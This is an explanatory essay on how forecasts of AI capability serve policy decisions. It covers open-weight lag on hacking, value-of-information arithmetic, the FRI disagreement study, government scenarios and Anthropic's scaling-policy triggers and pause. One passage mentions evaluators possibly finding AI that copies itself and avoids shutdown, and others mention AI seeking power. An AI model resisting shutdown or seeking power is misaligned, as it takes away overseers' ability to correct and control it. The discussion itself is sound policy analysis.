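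A government that waits for public evidence also starts late by the length of the lag. On the steady path in the first table, a three-month lag would use up the two months to spare and leave the policy about a month late.

Outsiders now have a little more information about unreleased systems. Cotra and Denain's analysis of OpenAI's loss shows an internal model separately from the released ones. Faisal notes that the lowest loss on Anthropic's published curve belongs to its most capable internal system. But two points on loss curves don't show how far ahead the companies usually are on dangerous abilities.

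Rules that apply only when a company releases a model are least useful if the main danger is AI speeding up AI research, since that can happen entirely inside the company. SB 53 covers internal use to some extent, because it requires large developers to give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Amodei has proposed going further, with companies waiting a set number of days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for AI research.

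Rules tied to a model's release could plausibly fail in harmful ways, but outsiders would struggle to document such a failure. They would need to know what an internal system could do and when, and companies rarely disclose that.

### The delay before open-weight models catch up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore treats the delay between the best closed models and comparable open ones as preparation time for defenders. Policymakers who overestimate this delay will act too late, while those who underestimate it may restrict open models early and lose some of their benefits, such as private hosting and independent safety research.

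The estimates depend on the ability and the date. The table combines AISI's results with those listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| What was compared | Period or date of estimate | Delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall capability | October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall capability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
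| Hacking | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

If a security agency had assumed that open models were four months behind in hacking, as they were in overall capability, it would have expected them to catch up two or three months sooner than Epoch AI's October estimate implies. The estimated delay also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a delay of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare their models for tests they can see.

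If AISI's range of 4 to 7 months held for Mythos Preview, defenders would have until some time between August and November 2026. A defender who planned for a full year would have expected to have until April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so even an accurate measurement of past delays can be a poor forecast.

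Open models can also be cheaper to use. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model didn't get as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success in them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

The closest thing to a documented failure in this area concerns software updates. Mozilla's repairs to its Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update, which is safe only if attackers need longer to exploit a repair than Mozilla needs to deliver it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The researchers didn't attack users, but they showed that Mozilla can no longer count on attackers being slower.

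### The objection from detail

A detailed path is always less likely than the date it leads to. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ = 11%

A date forecast doesn't have this problem, because it counts every path that reaches the threshold by that date. Yet people often find the detailed version more convincing. In a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, professional forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US–Soviet relations as more likely than a separate group rated the break alone. A vivid AI scenario could similarly mislead officials into preparing for that scenario and neglecting the others.

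The arithmetic is correct, but a policy rarely depends on the whole story coming true. In the first table, the result depends only on how long AI takes to get from 32 to 512 hours. A forecaster can estimate a range for that time without predicting which company leads, how the public reacts or what happens afterwards.

A policy based on the date alone still assumes something about the path. The government in the example could wait until 32 hours only because it expected steady growth. Suppose a forecaster is certain when 2,048 hours will be reached, but gives the steady path a 60% chance and each surge 20%. The policy then has a 40% chance of being late, and a forecast that gives only the date leaves out that risk.

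In a further reply, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios for planning, instead of searching for the single most likely one. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it improbable, because the consequences would be severe and the preparation takes years. On this view, a scenario can be worth planning for even if its probability is 11% or much lower.

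Presenting several contrasting paths, each with a stated probability, makes it harder for readers to mistake one of them for the forecast, but they may still remember the most dramatic one. This approach therefore answers the complaint about low probability better than the complaint about persuasion. Sarma and colleagues also see an opposite danger, that planners will settle on whichever future is comfortable and seems probable. Giving only a date does little to prevent that.

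### When a date is enough

A date alone is enough when nothing that happens before the threshold affects the decision. If the harm in the first table became possible only at 2,048 hours, a government could start work in month 48 and have its policy in force in month 72 on all three paths. Two people who bet on whether AGI will exist by 2035 need only a probability that it will.

Some decisions don't even require a forecast of the date. Sarma and colleagues think governments should keep investing in innovation whatever they believe about timelines. Basic software security is also worth paying for on every path in the table.

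## Choosing and using a forecast for a decision

A forecast helps with a decision only if a different forecast would have led to a different choice. It therefore makes sense to begin with the decision and work back to the forecast:

1. Name the decision and its lead time, which is the time between making the decision and its taking effect.
2. Find the variable that would change the decision, such as a particular hacking ability or the number of jobs lost.
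3. Choose the kind of forecast. A date is enough if only the final threshold matters. If something that happens earlier matters, the decision needs a path.
4. Set a trigger, an observable value that starts the action early enough for it to work.
5. Fix a review date for checking the forecast, the trigger and the measure itself, even if nothing seems to have changed.

For step 4, suppose that a harm becomes possible at some level of capability, and that capability doubles every d months. Then

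trigger = harm level ÷ 2^((lead time + reporting delay) ÷ d)

In an invented example, an agency needs 12 months to set up a security programme against a harm that becomes possible at a time horizon of 160 hours, and test results arrive two months late. The agency therefore needs to start 14 months early. That is two doublings early, at 40 hours, if horizons double every seven months, and four doublings early, at 10 hours, if they double every 3.5 months. With public models at 27 hours, the agency has some time left in the first case and none in the second.

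The review date matters because capabilities can grow a lot between reviews. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. Indicators also become less useful as models approach the top score. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which models were still well below experts, but models had nearly saturated it by September.

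### What information is worth

The *value of information* is how much learning something before a decision lowers the decision's expected cost. Suppose a planner gives a fast path a 40% chance. Preparing costs 10 on either path. Being unprepared costs 40 on the fast path and nothing on the slow one.

If she learns nothing more, preparing costs 10 and not preparing costs 0.4 × 40 = 16 on average, so she prepares. If she could learn the path first, she would prepare only when it was fast, at an average cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Perfect knowledge of the path is therefore worth 10 − 4 = 6, and she shouldn't pay more than that for any forecast.

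Real indicators make mistakes. Take one that is right 80% of the time on both paths:

- It points to the fast path with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and she prepares.
- It wrongly points to the slow path with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the fast path catches her unprepared.
- Her expected cost is 0.44 × 10 + 0.08 × 40 = 7.6, so the indicator is worth 2.4.

Now suppose that AGI arrives in 2032 on both paths. Learning this date leaves the chance of the fast path at 40%, so she prepares as before and the date has no value for her decision. This case is extreme because early dates usually go with fast paths, which gives a date forecast some value as indirect evidence of the path.

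An indicator can also be too inaccurate to have any value. If it is right with probability q, its value in this example is 18q − 12, which falls to zero when q is two-thirds. Below that, she should ignore it and prepare anyway. Delay also reduces an indicator's value. If waiting for the 80% indicator raised the cost of preparing from 10 to 15, her expected cost would be 9.8 and the indicator would be worth only 0.2.

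### Which questions would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute applied a similar calculation to beliefs about AI risk in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views. Half were domain experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

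The discussion did little to change either group's estimates. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had received more attention since GPT-4's release.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

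An example from the study shows why even a good question has such a small effect. A concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and the other would raise it to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average is still 25%, as the expected-revision test requires, and her estimate will most likely move by less than five points. The institute also notes that if one question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

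The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak for both groups. Much of what forecasters measure would therefore do little to resolve this dispute.

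Agreeing on when AI would arrive didn't resolve the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would beat humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

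These 22 people were chosen because they disagreed, and better questions may have appeared since 2023. The study also measured beliefs, not decisions. One participant thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of catastrophe should lead to the same policy. In the planner's example, preparing is worthwhile whenever the fast path has more than a 25% chance, so lowering the estimate from 90% to 50% doesn't change the decision, but lowering it from 27% to 23% does.

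### RAND's framework

A planner rarely knows the probabilities and costs this precisely. Sarma and colleagues' RAND report offers a rougher guide to which signals to trust and which policies depend on them. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The report's mistake about full automation of labour is a reason to check its details, though people make such mistakes too.

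The report rates six signals on robustness, meaning how consistent and independent they are, not how well they predict an arrival date. It rates trends in compute, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust, and the continuation of scaling laws as moderately robust. Specific dates and forecasts of economic impact get the lowest rating. The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates is generous, since the methods behind those dates aren't fully independent.

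Sarma and colleagues then separate policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on the timeline. Governments can use technical expertise, forums for international coordination and the ability to test AI systems whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if timelines are long. Officials who choose a policy that depends on the timeline should say which timeline they assume and when they will reconsider it.

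Different policies need different triggers. Security policy should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. Governments therefore need access to models before release. Labour policy can respond to observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity.

But a government that waits for job losses before it designs a response will be late, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration. Under the procedure above, the government should therefore start building the system early and decide separately when to pay out money, which has a short lead time and can wait for the data. Even this may fail if AI replaces many kinds of office work at once and there are no jobs to retrain people for.

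Some people argue for preparing early because too little preparation does more harm than too much. Sarma and colleagues partly agree, and for security they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. But they warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending. Premature rules may also favour large companies, restrict defensive uses of AI and prevent research whose lost benefits nobody could measure. Their answer is to look for actions that work reasonably well in every scenario. That is good advice where such actions exist, but there may be none for the hardest choices, such as whether to restrict open-weight models.

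### Government scenarios

Two public bodies have published scenarios for AI in 2030. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four for the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five.

| AI progress by 2030 | OECD, February 2026 | UK government, June 2026 |
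| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | Progress Stalls | None |
| Slows | Progress Slows | Slow Burn; Open Frontier |
| Continues at about the current pace | Progress Continues | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy |
| Speeds up sharply | Progress Accelerates | Take-Off |

The OECD's scenarios differ in what AI can do. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI handles many professional computer tasks that take a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly expected something between slowing and continuing, but all of them thought a wide range was plausible.

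The UK scenarios also vary in who controls AI, how secure it is, how widely people use it, what happens to jobs and how well countries cooperate. AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but security measures contain most harms in the first and struggle to do so in the second. A security department with a correct forecast of capability would therefore still not know which of the two to plan for.

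Hobbs and colleagues ask policymakers to consider the full range of trajectories. The Government Office for Science is more practical and tells departments to test their policies against each of its scenarios, work out what they would have to change, and write more detailed scenarios for their own fields. The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government, so that a department can add its own policy and see what difference it makes.

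The OECD's analysis stops at October 2025, and its stall scenario keeps capabilities at roughly the level they had reached by then. Models have since improved far beyond that level. Progress could still stall from a higher starting point, and Hobbs and colleagues themselves mention that it could be rapid until 2027 and then plateau.

Neither set includes probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues think the evidence is too uncertain to assign any, and the Government Office for Science says that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. A planner can still compare choices by their regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the same path. In the earlier example, preparing on the slow path wastes 10, a regret of 10. Failing to prepare on the fast path leads to a loss of 40 instead of 10, a regret of 30. Preparing has the smaller maximum regret.

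But this rule gives the same answer even if the fast path has only a 1% chance, when the average loss from not preparing would be just 0.4. Scenarios are good for finding weaknesses in a plan, but deciding how much to spend on fixing each one requires at least a rough probability.

### The dispute over binding triggers

People disagree about whether reaching a trigger should start an action automatically or only prompt a review. Sarma and colleagues favour a review. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what they mean once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They suggest holding a review if, for example, AI automates more than half of AI research.

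This history can also support the case for binding triggers. Most of those milestones had no planned response, so it isn't surprising that nothing happened. Supporters worry that people under commercial or political pressure will always find a reason to wait.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented test. In September 2023 the company adopted if-then commitments: if a model passed a certain capability level, it would require stricter safeguards. The company also said it would pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time. It dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a move from a "binary trigger" to more flexible responses.

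Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company added that government action had been slow and that it couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone.

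Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add two reasons from the company's side. If Anthropic paused while competitors carried on, less careful developers might take the lead. The company also had an incentive not to declare that it had passed a threshold, because passing one could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. This incentive could affect any trigger if the people who decide whether AI has reached it must also pay for the response.

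Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the change at first but became more positive. They point out that the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors weren't taking similar measures, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that an actual pause would have warned everyone else more credibly than a published report can.

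Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer believe any AI company's safety promises. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original aim of the policy was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that this only requires that falling short would be embarrassing.

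The record partly supports him. Anthropic developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons to meet its own standard, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025 without being certain that its models needed them. The commitment worked when one company could manage the response alone, but Anthropic withdrew its much more demanding promise to pause before having to keep it.

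The new policy relies more on reviews. Anthropic publishes safety goals that it doesn't consider binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon more than triples in six months.

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no binding trigger required it to, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. Companies can evidently slow down voluntarily, but outsiders have no guarantee that Anthropic will do so again or for long enough.

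Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days between training a frontier model and using it for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both waits in AI Futures Project's takeoff model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse.

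Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If each day of waiting adds about two days of delay, a one-year delay would require waiting almost six months. These numbers depend on a model with many uncertain settings, but a date forecast alone couldn't have produced them, because it doesn't represent how one AI model helps build the next.

Even a perfect estimate of the delay wouldn't settle how long to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate from there.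 The two disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs, which forecasts of AI capability don't cover.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can help cause the events it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips. Gordon Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the trend. The industry based its technology plans on the trend, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their spending.

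AI forecasts could also be self-fulfilling if predictions of rapid progress attract money and talented researchers. Pessimistic forecasts could slow progress by discouraging investment. Nobody has measured how large these effects are. Even for Moore's law, we don't know how much of the steady improvement in chips happened because the industry shared a target.

A warning can have the opposite effect and prevent what it predicts. Suppose a harm has a 40% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and every 10 points of announced risk leads people to take precautions that remove 5 points. Announcing 40% lowers the real risk to 20%, so the forecast turns out to be too high. The only announcement that matches its own result is r, where

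r = 40 − 0.5 × r

which gives about 27%. But announcing 27% instead of 40% leaves people in more danger. A forecaster can avoid this choice between accuracy and safety by publishing conditional forecasts, here 40% if nobody takes precautions and a lower figure for each plan under consideration.

Conditional forecasts are also more useful to decision-makers. Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a 20% chance of some event doesn't show whether a particular action would change that chance. Gould and Bostock's calculation estimates the effect of the waiting period by comparing the same path with and without it.

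Anthropic may be providing a current example of how a forecast can affect its own accuracy. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) based its case for slowing down partly on how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer. If Anthropic's delay and similar steps slow progress, forecasts that extended the summer's trend will be too high, partly because that trend persuaded people to act. Anyone who later scores those forecasts should check which policies the forecasters assumed.

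### Evidence that forecasts improve decisions

There is very little direct evidence that either date or path forecasts lead to better decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its earlier scenarios widely and that the scenarios remain in regular demand. This shows that officials find the scenarios useful, but not that the scenarios improved their decisions. Sarma and colleagues' framework is a set of reasoned recommendations that nobody has tested on real decisions.

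Anthropic's record is more direct evidence about triggers, because the company says its commitments led it to build safeguards. But those commitments depended on measured capabilities, not forecasts, and the company is judging its own policy. The value-of-information example shows only that, with suitable numbers, a forecast of the path can be worth more than a forecast of the date.

Researchers could fairly test whether either kind of forecast improves decisions by giving similar planning teams a date forecast, a path forecast or neither, recording their choices, and later comparing the costs. They would need many decisions, since a good choice can turn out badly by chance. Decisions with short lead times, such as how many security staff to hire or when to replace old software, could give results within a year or two.
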